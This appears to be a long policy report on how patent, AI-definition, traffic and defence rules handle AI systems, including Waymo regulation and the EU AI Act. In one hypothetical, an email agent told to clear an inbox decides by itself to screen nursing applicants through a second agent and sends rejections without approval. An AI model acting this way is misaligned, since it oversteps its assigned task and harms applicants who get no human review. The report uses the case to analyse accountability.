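For its February 2024 guidance, the USPTO borrowed a test that courts use when several people claim to have invented something together. Under this test, called the *Pannu* factors after a 1998 case, each person must contribute significantly to the invention's conception or reduction to practice. The contribution must not be insignificant in quality compared with the whole invention, and the person must do more than explain what is already well known.

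The USPTO applied these factors to a single person working with AI. In effect, it treated the AI system as a collaborator that could contribute to the invention but could not be named on the patent. The person had to contribute significantly to every claim (a numbered statement of what the patent covers) but did not have to conceive the whole invention alone.

In November 2025, under a new administration, the USPTO withdrew all of this in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*. It reasoned that the *Pannu* factors compare people with one another, so they don't apply when only one person is involved. That person must meet the ordinary test of conception. The new guidance calls AI systems "instruments used by human inventors", even though they may "generate ideas", and compares them to laboratory equipment and research databases.

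A separate sentence says that AI systems cannot be named as inventors, "regardless of their sophistication", because they are not natural persons. This rule comes from *Thaler v. Vidal* and depends on legal status. Calling AI an instrument is a legal characterisation, in which "tool" covers anything that helps a human inventor without being a person.

The USPTO said in its public alert, *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025), that it made the change to implement an executive order telling agencies to revise the previous administration's policies to promote American leadership in AI. It did not attribute the change to any new finding about what AI can do.

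### A compound that nobody conceived

Suppose Lena, a chemist at a drug company, asks an AI agent to find a compound that blocks a certain enzyme without harming the liver. The agent designs 3,000 candidates, rejects most of them in simulations and orders six from an automated laboratory. It then sends her the structure and test results of the one that worked. Lena reads them and agrees that the compound is what she wanted.

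The compound may have no inventor. The agent doesn't qualify because it is not a natural person. Lena had a goal but no idea what the compound would look like until the report arrived. The developers of the general-purpose AI model behind the agent had never heard of her project. Her employer can acquire rights from an inventor, but it cannot be one. Under the 2024 guidance, the applicant had to cancel or amend any claim to which no person had contributed significantly, so the compound could be new and useful but still impossible to patent.

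The 2025 guidance gives Lena a better argument. In it, the USPTO asks whether the person "possessed knowledge of all the limitations of the claimed invention", and after reading the report she can describe the compound exactly. If the agent is laboratory equipment, she could say she learned the structure from it as she might read a result off an instrument. The USPTO also cites cases that let inventors take ideas from books and from other people.

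The argument is probably too generous to Lena. The test still requires the idea to form in the inventor's mind, and the agent gave her a finished solution. The 2024 guidance cited a case in which deriving someone else's invention and appreciating it did not amount to conception. Lena's lawyer could answer that this rule concerns inventions taken from another person, and that the USPTO maintains AI is not a person. The 2025 guidance doesn't address this point.

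The new test could also be stricter than the old one. Suppose Lena had designed half of the structure and the agent had completed it. In 2024 her half might well have counted as a significant contribution. Read literally, the 2025 guidance requires her to have conceived the invention, but she had only half of it in mind, and calling the AI system a tool does not give her credit for the other half.

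One reply is that chemists rarely do as little as Lena did. The 2024 guidance recognised that someone could contribute significantly by designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution. A chemist who specified the core of the molecule and where it should bind would have a stronger claim than one who named only the enzyme. The USPTO published an example about a cancer drug to show how a person could qualify as an inventor (WilmerHale, *USPTO Issues Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, 2024).

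A person can also qualify as an inventor through experiments. In unpredictable fields such as chemistry, courts sometimes hold that conception of a compound is complete only when someone has made it successfully. If Lena had made and tested the compound herself, she might have become an inventor, but an automated laboratory did the work. Under the 2024 guidance, people who built or trained an AI system to solve a specific problem could also be inventors of the solution. This might help the makers of a program designed for that enzyme, but not the developers of a general-purpose model.

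Professional bodies disagreed about how often such cases would arise. When the USPTO asked for comments in 2023, the American Intellectual Property Law Association replied that the core inventive ideas still came from people. The International Federation of Intellectual Property Attorneys thought AI was becoming able to make patentable contributions when a person had only directed it towards a problem. That description fits Lena's case, and AI agents that choose their own steps make such cases easier to produce.

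One could also accept that there is no inventor and defend denying the patent. Patents exist to encourage people to invent, and in 2024 the USPTO said it did not want to lock up innovations created without human ingenuity. If an agent can find the compound from one sentence, the public may not need to offer a monopoly to get it found. But finding a compound is only the start of developing a drug. Lena's employer may still have to pay for years of trials, and it has less reason to fund them without a patent on the compound.

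An examiner might never learn how little Lena did. The USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, and Lena would sign a statement that she believes she is one. Her role would more likely be questioned years later, if the company sued a competitor for copying the drug and the competitor's lawyers obtained her prompts. Her employer therefore has good reason to have a chemist choose part of the structure, and record the choice, before the agent finishes the job.

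## What did official definitions of an AI system miss, and how were they corrected?

Copyright and patent officials can manage without a definition of AI because their rules depend on what a person contributed, but a government that wants to regulate AI systems directly has to define them. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a definition as part of its AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Principles are not binding, but lawmakers borrowed the definition. In 2020, for example, the US Congress put most of it into a federal statute.

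The OECD's definition of an AI system covered machine-based systems that produce outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". That phrase based the definition on an assumed limit of AI systems, that they pursue only the objectives people set for them. In November 2023 the OECD deleted "human-defined" and changed much of the rest of the definition.

### How the OECD changed its definition

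The table compares the two versions and gives the reasons that the OECD published at the time.

| 2019 wording | 2023 wording | Systems behind the change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Chatbots such as ChatGPT; self-driving systems | Developers program some objectives directly. Others are implicit in a system's rules, or the system learns them. |
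| "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Image recognition, among others | Input from people or machines plays an important part in how systems work. |
| No mention of content | "content" added to the outputs | Generative AI, which produces text, images or video | The change makes clear that the Principles apply to generative AI. |
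| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | None in particular | Virtual environments are real too. |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Recommender systems; voice recognition that adjusts to its user | Some systems keep changing after release. The old wording could also suggest that a single system's autonomy varies over time. |

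Adding "content" probably brought in no new systems, since the OECD regards content as technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. Deleting "human-defined" mattered more because it removed a possible dispute over systems like ChatGPT. ChatGPT's developers didn't program its objectives explicitly, and the model acquired them partly by imitating human text and partly from people's feedback on its answers. Under the old wording, a company could have argued that nobody had defined those objectives, and a regulator could have replied that the developers defined the training process.

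The OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum on the revision in March 2024. The OECD's *What is AI?*, a post that summarises the memorandum, explains that adaptiveness matters to regulators because a system that keeps learning after its release may no longer behave as it did when it was tested. A regulator would need assurances about every future version, which is much harder than testing a system that stays the same.

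The OECD's council had asked for a report on the Principles within five years, by May 2024. Member countries updated the definition before finishing that report. The OECD explains that they wanted the definition to remain technically accurate, particularly about generative AI, and saw a chance to align it with rules under discussion in the European Union and Japan. EU negotiators reached a political agreement on their AI Act on 8 December 2023, a month after the revision. A new definition in May 2024 would probably have come too late to influence the negotiators.

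The revision did not change laws that had already copied the old text. President Biden adopted the 2020 US statute's definition, which still referred to "human-defined objectives", in an executive order on 30 October 2023, nine days before the OECD dropped the phrase. In a collection of commentaries by Custis, Walker and colleagues, Walker counts six executive orders under Presidents Biden and Trump that used the statute's definition. He objects that developers increasingly design AI agents to define their own intentions, and suggests changing the phrase to "direct or indirect human-defined objectives". That would keep most agents within the definition, but lawyers would have to argue about how indirect a person's role can be.

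Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who contributed to the same collection, thinks the OECD's revision made the definition worse. She finds "implicit objectives" unclear and objects that the new text no longer mentions the people who build AI systems. She also argues that "infers" suggests a mind, and that the definition now covers traditional weather forecasting. Her complaint about clarity is fair, but a definition that sets a law's scope doesn't need to mention the developer, since the law can assign responsibility in a separate provision. If the definition requires a person to have set the objectives, a system that develops its own could fall outside the law.

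### Can every objective be traced back to a person?

In the memorandum, the OECD kept part of the assumption it had dropped from the definition. It maintains that an AI system's objectives and development "can always be traced back to a human" who began the development process, but acknowledges that some systems can develop "implicit sub-objectives" and sometimes set objectives for other systems.

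Suppose Tomás, a nursing home manager, has an office agent that its maker sells for handling email and calendars. He tells it to clear his inbox by Friday. The inbox contains sixty applications for a nursing job. To reduce the pile, the agent decides to have a second agent score the applicants. The first agent has learned from old emails that Tomás usually answers short messages, so it tells the second to favor short letters. The first agent then sends rejections to the forty lowest-scoring applicants.

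A company developed the agent and Tomás gave it a task, so people were clearly at the start of this process. If the OECD means only this, its statement is true of any system that people build. It would stay true even if AI systems built other AI systems, because people would still be at the start of the longer chain. A regulator would learn very little from it. If the OECD means that a person chose each objective, the statement is false here, since nobody decided to prefer nurses who write short letters.

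The memorandum's wording fits the weaker meaning, because it refers to whoever started the development process. Its list of objectives also fits poorly with the stronger meaning. A developer may encode an objective directly, or write a rule such as stopping at red lights, which serves the unstated aim of avoiding accidents. But an objective may also be implicit in training data, and then the engineer "may not know" what it is. Some systems learn about their users' objectives only by interacting with those users.

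Custis gives an example between the two meanings. Anthropic has trained models using feedback from other AI models, which follow principles that people wrote. She suggests these principles are at least one level more abstract than objectives, so people influence what the system pursues without specifying it.

The OECD deliberately left liability out of the definition but noted that responsibility for harm "ultimately rests with humans". This legal characterisation does not settle whether a rejected nurse should complain to Tomás or to the agent's developer.

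### Two other accounts of autonomy

The OECD, the standards bodies and the British government all used the word "autonomy", but meant different things by it. The OECD defines it as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement, after people have delegated that freedom to it. Nearly every AI system has some autonomy in this sense.

ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard on AI terminology from two international standards bodies, is much stricter. It calls a system autonomous only if the system can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. It describes other systems by their level of automation. In 2022 this definition would have excluded nearly all software in use. Tomás's agent arguably meets it, because the agent moved from handling email to selecting staff without anyone being involved, although its maker could reply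 that answering applications is still handling email.

The standard also defines an AI system as one that works towards human-defined objectives. Read strictly, the two definitions conflict. A system that replaces its goal with one of its own becomes autonomous but stops pursuing human-defined objectives, so it may no longer count as an AI system. The hospital law in the first section had the same fault. The fault matters less here because the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts its terms.

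The British government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, identified AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, rather than by a fixed legal definition. It linked each to a problem for regulators. Adaptivity comes from training, which can give a system abilities its programmers did not foresee and make its results hard to explain. Autonomy means that some systems make decisions without a person's express intent or ongoing control, which makes it hard to assign responsibility.

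Under this approach, a system fits the description better as it becomes more capable. The British term "adaptivity" is broader than the OECD's "adaptiveness after deployment", because a model can have it even if it never changes after training. The two characteristics leave borderline cases uncertain, but the British government could tolerate that more easily than the EU could, because it planned to rely on existing regulators and did not initially attach new legal duties to the definition.

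### How the EU abandoned its list of techniques

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal's *Explanatory Memorandum* described the benefits of AI as better prediction, more efficient operations and personalised services. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the Act would ban systems with unacceptable risks and impose strict obligations on high-risk ones.

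The European Commission defined an AI system as software that was built with techniques from a list and that worked towards human-defined objectives. *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) traces that definition through the legislative process. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each wrote their own version before negotiating the final text.

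| Text | Techniques | Objectives | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | A list in an annex | "human-defined" | No separate rules |
| Council, late 2022 | Two broad types in the definition | "a given set of objectives" | Rules for general-purpose AI systems |
| Parliament, June 2023 | None in the definition | "explicit or implicit" | Rules for foundation models |
| Final law, 2024 | None in the definition; two broad types in a recital | "explicit or implicit" | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |

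The Commission's list had three groups: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based methods, such as programs that apply rules written by doctors; and statistical, search and optimisation methods. Because the methods in the third group are common in ordinary software, critics complained that almost any program would count as AI. Others feared that a developer could avoid the law by using a technique that was not on the list. The proposal would have given the Commission a delegated power to update the list, but that would not have addressed the complaint that the list was too broad.

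The Council deleted the annex and named only machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches in its definition. But it moved many of the disputed statistical methods into recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, so the definition narrowed less than it appeared to. The Parliament removed all techniques from the definition. It also replaced "human-defined" with "explicit or implicit", which some scholars criticised for inviting science-fiction scenarios in which machines have aims of their own.

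The OECD's 2023 wording drew on ideas from all three drafts. Trincado Castán points out that "content" was in the Commission's original proposal, the reference to inference was in the Council's text, and "explicit or implicit" was in the Parliament's. The final Act closely followed the OECD's version. It covers a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers how to produce outputs.

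Removing the list solved the problem of unlisted techniques, but it also removed the power to update that part of the definition without new legislation. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out which articles the Commission can now change or supplement by delegated act, and the article that defines an AI system is not among them. The Commission can issue guidelines on the definition but cannot change its wording.

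### Why general-purpose models did not fit

The Act's treatment of high-risk systems depends heavily on intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind for a system. This works well for a company that sells a program for screening job applications. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company can tell in advance that it must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight.

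A general-purpose AI model has no single intended purpose. The same model may help one customer screen nurses, another write advertisements and a third summarise court cases. Trincado Castán discusses whether the model's provider must therefore meet the requirements for every high-risk use that a customer might find. That would require the provider to prepare for uses it knew nothing about, but without such a requirement it might have few duties, even though many high-risk products depended on its model.

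The 2021 proposal had no separate rules to resolve this. The Council added provisions on general-purpose AI systems, and the Parliament added others on foundation models, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. During the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy wanted companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council's meetings, wanted binding rules.

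Binding rules prevailed, and Chapter V of the Act applies them to any model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", according to the definition quoted in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). Providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. They have further duties for models with systemic risk, meaning those above a compute threshold or designated by the Commission.

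This definition describes what a model can do, so a model will not leave the category by becoming more capable. However, *AI Agents Under EU Law* observes that a frontier model could be too narrow to meet it. For example, a very powerful model that could only design proteins might not show "significant generality", however dangerous some of the proteins were.

Chapter V added duties for models but left the high-risk rules dependent on intended purpose. In July 2026 the European Union went further for one kind of harm, banning AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if it intends a system to generate such material, or if the system's design or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate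 safety measures.

The ban applies from 2 December 2026. Its approach suits general-purpose image generators because their providers can always truthfully say they intended something else. The EU has not extended this approach to the high-risk category as a whole.

### How the Commission reads the definition

In February 2025 the Commission announced guidelines on how it interprets the Act's definition of an AI system (*The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, 2025). It formally adopted them that July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

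The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) require little autonomy. A system is autonomous enough if it can generate an output that a person has not explicitly and exactly specified, even if someone has to enter the input by hand. A spam filter meets this requirement, although it would not be autonomous under the ISO standard. Adaptiveness is optional, because the Act provides only that a system "may" have it.

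The Commission also explains that a recommendation becomes a decision when it takes effect automatically. The Act lists both as outputs, so a system that becomes able to act on its own recommendations is still an AI system. The hospital law would have stopped covering the ordering program once it could do this.

Inference is the main test for separating AI from other software. The Act's recitals exclude systems that only follow rules written entirely by people, and the guidelines give examples such as sorting a customer database. The guidelines also exclude standard spreadsheets without AI functions, which had troubled New York City's task force.

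Other exclusions are harder to justify. In its guidelines, the Commission accepts that some systems can infer but excludes them because of their "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output". It excludes some simple prediction systems because of their performance, even though they technically use machine learning. It also treats long-established use as a possible sign that certain optimisation systems do no more than basic data processing. The Commission has therefore brought back a limit-based definition, this time to exclude weak systems. What counts as AI could change as people become used to it. The OECD noticed, for example, that much of the public no longer thinks of software that reads printed text as AI, although it uses textbook AI methods.

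The exclusions also produce inconsistencies. The OECD uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, to illustrate AI that reasons from knowledge supplied by people. In its guidelines, the European Commission gives a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by preset rules as an example of software outside the definition, although Deep Blue worked in broadly that way. Yet the same guidelines list search methods among the techniques that make a system AI.

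Misclassifying a chess program is unlikely to harm anyone, but the guidelines' discussion of excluded systems also mentions linear and logistic regression, two old statistical methods. A bank that uses logistic regression to decide who gets a loan could argue that it has no AI system, while a competitor using a newer method would have to meet the high-risk requirements. Applicants might face the same risk of unfair treatment from either bank.

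### Does the definition cover AI agents?

The Act does not define an AI agent. In November 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had asked the Commission to clarify its position, warning that the definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has described agents as "mainly" having elements of general-purpose AI systems, according to MLex's *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*.

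The Commission had given a firmer answer by May 2026, when the law firm ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reported on the Commission's updated guidance. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* takes the view that the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents". An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and has an interface, which together make it an AI system. The Commission says that it is difficult to be more precise than "typically" and that its views are preliminary.

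The Commission is probably right about scope. The Act's list of outputs is open-ended, since it begins with "such as", and it includes decisions that can influence virtual environments. When Tomás's agent sends a rejection email, its decision has effects outside the system. It would be strange for software to fall outside the definition because it also carries out its decisions.

Legislators could have changed the wording in July 2026 but did not. The European Union did add "Agentic AI" under "emerging AI technologies" in a list of codes for the organisations that check high-risk systems, but it did not define the term. The codes indicate which types of system an organisation is qualified to assess and do not create a separate legal category of agents.

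Several of the Act's rules now apply to agents. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Since then, providers have had to ensure that interactive systems tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission's guidance on this duty gives agents as an example, according to *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* by the industry body AAIF. An underlying model's autonomy and use of tools can also determine whether the Commission designates it as having systemic risk.

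It is harder to determine which duties apply when an agent chooses a use that nobody planned. The maker of Tomás's agent intended it for email and calendars, so the maker did not sell a high-risk recruitment system. Under Article 25, a business that changes a system's intended purpose can take on the provider's duties if the change makes the system high-risk. But Tomás only asked the agent to clear his inbox, and the agent turned that task into selecting job applicants. The Act does not clearly cover a change of purpose that neither the provider nor the user made.

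A regulator could argue that the provider should have foreseen that an email agent would receive job applications, or that Tomás used the agent for recruitment by leaving it to handle them. Either reading would make someone responsible, but neither clearly follows from a definition based on what the provider intended. Legislators have postponed the high-risk requirements for recruitment systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027.

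## What happened to rules that assumed a human driver or operator?

The EU's AI Act leaves it unclear who is responsible for an office agent that starts selecting nurses. Road traffic law has a similar gap because it gives most of its duties to the driver, who must keep to the speed limit, stop when a police officer signals and pay any fine. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that by November 2026 Waymo was running taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in 15 American cities.

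### Article 8 of the Vienna Convention

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic sets common traffic rules so that people can drive across borders. Under Article 8, every moving vehicle must have a driver, and every driver must "at all times be able to control his vehicle". The Convention defines a driver as a person, including someone guiding cattle along a road.

Article 8 does not mention what machines can do. Its drafters assumed that only people could drive. When that stopped being true, driverless cars broke the rule, whereas the ordering software fell outside the hospital law.

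Governments first dealt with the requirement that drivers control their vehicles. Cars that could brake or steer by themselves arguably took control away from the driver, even one sitting at the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs' *Consistency between the Convention on Road Traffic (1968) and Vehicle Technical Regulations* (2014) summarises a proposal to permit systems that control the vehicle in place of the driver. Under the resulting amendment, in force since March 2016, a system is compatible with Article 8 of the Convention if it meets international technical rules, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The amendment still assumed there was a driver who could override the system. The responsible UN working party was still discussing a revised version of a 2011 paper in June 2013, so the change took about five years.

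Article 34 bis went further by deeming the requirement of a driver satisfied while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with technical regulations for vehicles and national legislation on their operation. The definition of such a system printed in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (2021), covers hardware and software that carry out "on a sustained basis" all the real-time functions needed to move the vehicle, including watching the road and responding to events.

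The formal procedure for this amendment took eighteen months. The proposal reached the Secretary-General on 13 January 2021, according to the United Nations' *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021). Member states then had twelve months to reject it, and it took effect in July 2022.

The states could agree on Article 34 bis partly because it settles very little. It applies only within the territory of the country whose rules the system meets, so permission for a car to drive itself in one country does not extend to another. It also does not make the system the driver. For example, the Convention requires drivers to stop after an accident, but Article 34 bis does not transfer that duty to anyone, so each country has to decide who performs it.

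### Reading "driver" to include software

The United States never joined the 1968 Convention, but its federal safety standards for vehicle equipment were an obstacle to driverless cars. In November 2015 Google, whose car project later became Waymo, told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about a car it planned to build without a steering wheel or pedals. Federal rules defined the driver as the person sitting directly behind the steering controls, so no occupant of this car would have met that definition.

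Twelve weeks later, NHTSA (2016) replied that it would treat the self-driving system as the driver. The agency reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, it makes more sense to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

This was much faster than amending a treaty, but it did not get Google's car approved. The brake standard required a "foot control". NHTSA accepted that the software was the driver and understood Google's claim that it could stop the car safely, but an interpretation cannot override a regulation's plain words. Another standard required warning lights to be visible to the driver. NHTSA agreed that they only had to be visible to the software, but said it had no way to test this. It suggested that Google ask for exemptions until the agency could write new rules.

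Bennett Moses's advice to read old rules by their purpose therefore worked for "driver" but not for "foot control". Waymo has largely avoided the problem by installing its system in ordinary cars, such as Jaguars, that still have pedals and a steering wheel.

The letter also dealt only with equipment, so calling software the driver for the purpose of placing a warning light does not determine who pays when the vehicle speeds. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016) reports that Anthony Foxx, then Transportation Secretary, called the interpretation significant but said manufacturers still had to prove that their vehicles met federal standards.

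### Dividing the driver's duties

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in a self-driving vehicle and in a position to control it but is not controlling it. Suppose Maya is at the wheel of a car that the government has authorised to drive itself on motorways. If she switches the feature on and reads a book, she is the user-in-charge.

If the car speeds, Maya commits no offence. Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the car drives. For other purposes, the law still treats Maya as the driver. Her immunity does not cover her own condition or qualifications, so she can commit an offence by being drunk or unlicensed. She is also responsible for unpaid tolls, and for where the car is left if she chooses to walk away from it. If the car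 asks her to take over, she generally loses her immunity for its driving once the transition period ends.

Some cars will need no user-in-charge and may travel empty. A licensed operator has to oversee these cars, in addition to the company responsible for their driving.

This is the most thorough of the repairs because it divides duties by their purpose. Maya's sobriety matters only if she may have to drive, while responsibility for speeding belongs with whoever designed the software. Parliament also did not have to find every older law that mentions a driver, because a minister can use a delegated power to change how those laws apply to a user-in-charge. Courts must read later laws consistently with the new division of duties unless Parliament clearly intended otherwise.

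The Act's test of self-driving should also age fairly well. A vehicle passes if its maker intends a feature to let it travel autonomously and the feature can do so "safely and legally" in a given place and circumstances. As systems improve, more vehicles will pass in more places without any change to the wording. But there was little chance at first to see how well the division of duties worked, because the sections on the user-in-charge did not take effect when the Act passed.

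### Giving a ticket to an empty car

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised rules for driverless testing and commercial service in 2018, but police who saw a driverless car break a traffic rule still had no driver to cite. In September 2025, police in San Bruno only contacted Waymo about an alleged illegal U-turn because they couldn't issue a citation, according to Claycord (2026).

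Parking rules did not need to change, because a parking fine can go to a vehicle's owner. San Francisco issued Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, which cost the company $957,008 (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*).

A 2024 California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), addressed moving violations. The California DMV implemented it through rules announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Together, the law and rules divide a driver's duties as follows.

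| What a human driver does | What happens with a driverless car | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Receives a ticket for a moving violation | Police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer | The notice carries no set penalty |
| Speaks to police and firefighters, and moves the car when told | Remote staff must answer within 30 seconds and be able to immobilise the car | A citywide emergency could overwhelm the staff |
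| Keeps away from an emergency | The manufacturer must direct its fleet out of the area within two minutes of an official's message | Someone has to send the message |
| Holds a driving licence | The manufacturer needs a permit, and remote staff need driving licences | A licence test does not test the software |

The notices go to the manufacturer, which avoids the question of who the car's "operator" is. California law defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". In a driverless taxi, that could be the company, one of its employees or, arguably, the passenger who starts the ride.

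Phil Ting, the legislator behind the law, said it would treat driverless cars "as if there was a real person behind the wheel". A human driver would pay a fine and, after enough violations, lose their licence. The notices, which police could issue from 1 July 2026 according to the Miami Herald (2026), fall well short of that. An officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV. The police need not send the DMV a copy, so the agency depends on the company to report its own violations. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) adds that it is unclear what the DMV may do with a notice.

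The duty to answer emergency services addresses a more serious failure. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive. An officer could have waved human drivers through. The new 30-second limit applies only to answering the call, so Waymo would still need enough people to deal with hundreds of stranded cars at once.

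California's rules have also brought back human drivers, but outside the car. A remote driver controls the car, and a remote assistant advises the software when it can't handle a situation. Both must be natural persons with driving licences, but the DMV accepts foreign licences, so they can work from abroad.

### Waymo and the freeways

Citing cars one at a time does little about a fault that the whole fleet shares. On 18 May 2026 Waymo cars drove into construction zones on freeways. The company suspended its freeway service and updated its software to handle road closures better. By late July it was preparing to return to Bay Area freeways, as Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*.

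The update did not solve the problem. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo's recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 9 November three cars entered a closed construction area on Highway 101. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

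The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". The restriction lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo paused its freeway service in other markets too.

The DMV had gained the formal power to impose this kind of restriction only that April. Under the 2018 rules, it could suspend or revoke a company's permit, but nothing milder. When cars run by Cruise, a rival company, blocked emergency vehicles in August 2023, the agency had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet. The 2026 rules let it restrict a company by road type, location, hours or number of cars, so it could keep Waymo off freeways while the company's taxis continued to work on city streets.

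This power suits driverless cars better than ticketing, which is based on the assumption that one driver is at fault and that a fine will make that driver more careful. The two recalls that Rivers describes appear to cover Waymo's entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo's remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and it still had no fix on 30 November. California can assign the duty to obey an officer to anyone, but compliance still depends on the software recognising hand signals.

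Regulators still compare automated systems with human drivers. UN News (2026) reports that a UN regulation from June 2026 requires an automated system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and the British Act's safety principles refer to "careful and competent human drivers". Waymo's record shows why such a comparison needs more than one measure. The company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but crash rates don't measure whether a car understands a raised hand, as most competent drivers do. The UN regulation partly addresses this by also requiring manufacturers to demonstrate compliance with traffic rules.

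### A definition that no machine could meet

Traffic law underestimated what machines would do. The UK Ministry of Defence made the opposite mistake and defined autonomy so strictly that no existing machine qualified. Its doctrine on unmanned aircraft, published in 2011 and revised in 2017, reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", assess their surroundings, and choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. The 2011 text classed a system as automated if it followed rules and lacked a human level of situational understanding. By that standard, a Waymo taxi and a missile that searches an area and picks its own target are both automated.

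The ministry wanted to separate two words that people used interchangeably, since many aircraft described as autonomous only followed programmed instructions. The government also said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, but under the ministry's definition, that promise ruled out almost nothing that engineers could build.

In its April 2018 report *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence said the ministry's definition was out of step with those of most other governments, and that this made it harder for Britain to take a meaningful part in international debate. Other definitions, including the one in the US directive on autonomous weapons, are generally based on whether a weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The committee wanted a panel of military and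 AI experts to agree new wording within eight months. The government replied that the ministry had no plans to change the definition, and that Britain would keep seeking agreement in the United Nations talks on such weapons.

No new definition took its place. In a 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the ministry instead required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. When a second Lords committee called for an official definition of autonomous weapons in December 2023, the government declined, arguing that a narrow definition could soon be out of date and hinder international negotiations.

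The 2022 policy is an improvement because it applies to weapons that militaries can build, whatever their level of understanding. Its weakness is the phrase "context-appropriate", which lets the ministry judge how much human involvement its own weapons need. Without an agreed definition, Parliament also has no fixed category of weapons to ask about.

The ministry's old definition might now cover an office assistant that books meetings, while still leaving out a missile that finds and destroys radar stations by following fixed rules. AI agents can take a general goal, work out the steps and choose between alternatives, which is arguably what the ministry meant by understanding intent.

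## How did guidance written around the limits of chatbots age?

Advice for people who use chatbots describes products that its writers can try, whereas the Ministry of Defence had defined a kind of machine that nobody had built. The writers can check what they write, but the products may change within months. In December 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, senior judges in England and Wales issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2023). It lists legal analysis among the tasks "not recommended" for AI, because "the current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning".

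The judiciary has replaced the guidance twice without changing that sentence. No 2026 edition has appeared. The judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 October 2026, says the guidance was last updated in October 2025.

### Three editions compared

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's April 2025 edition and its October 2025 edition changed much of the text around the sentence.

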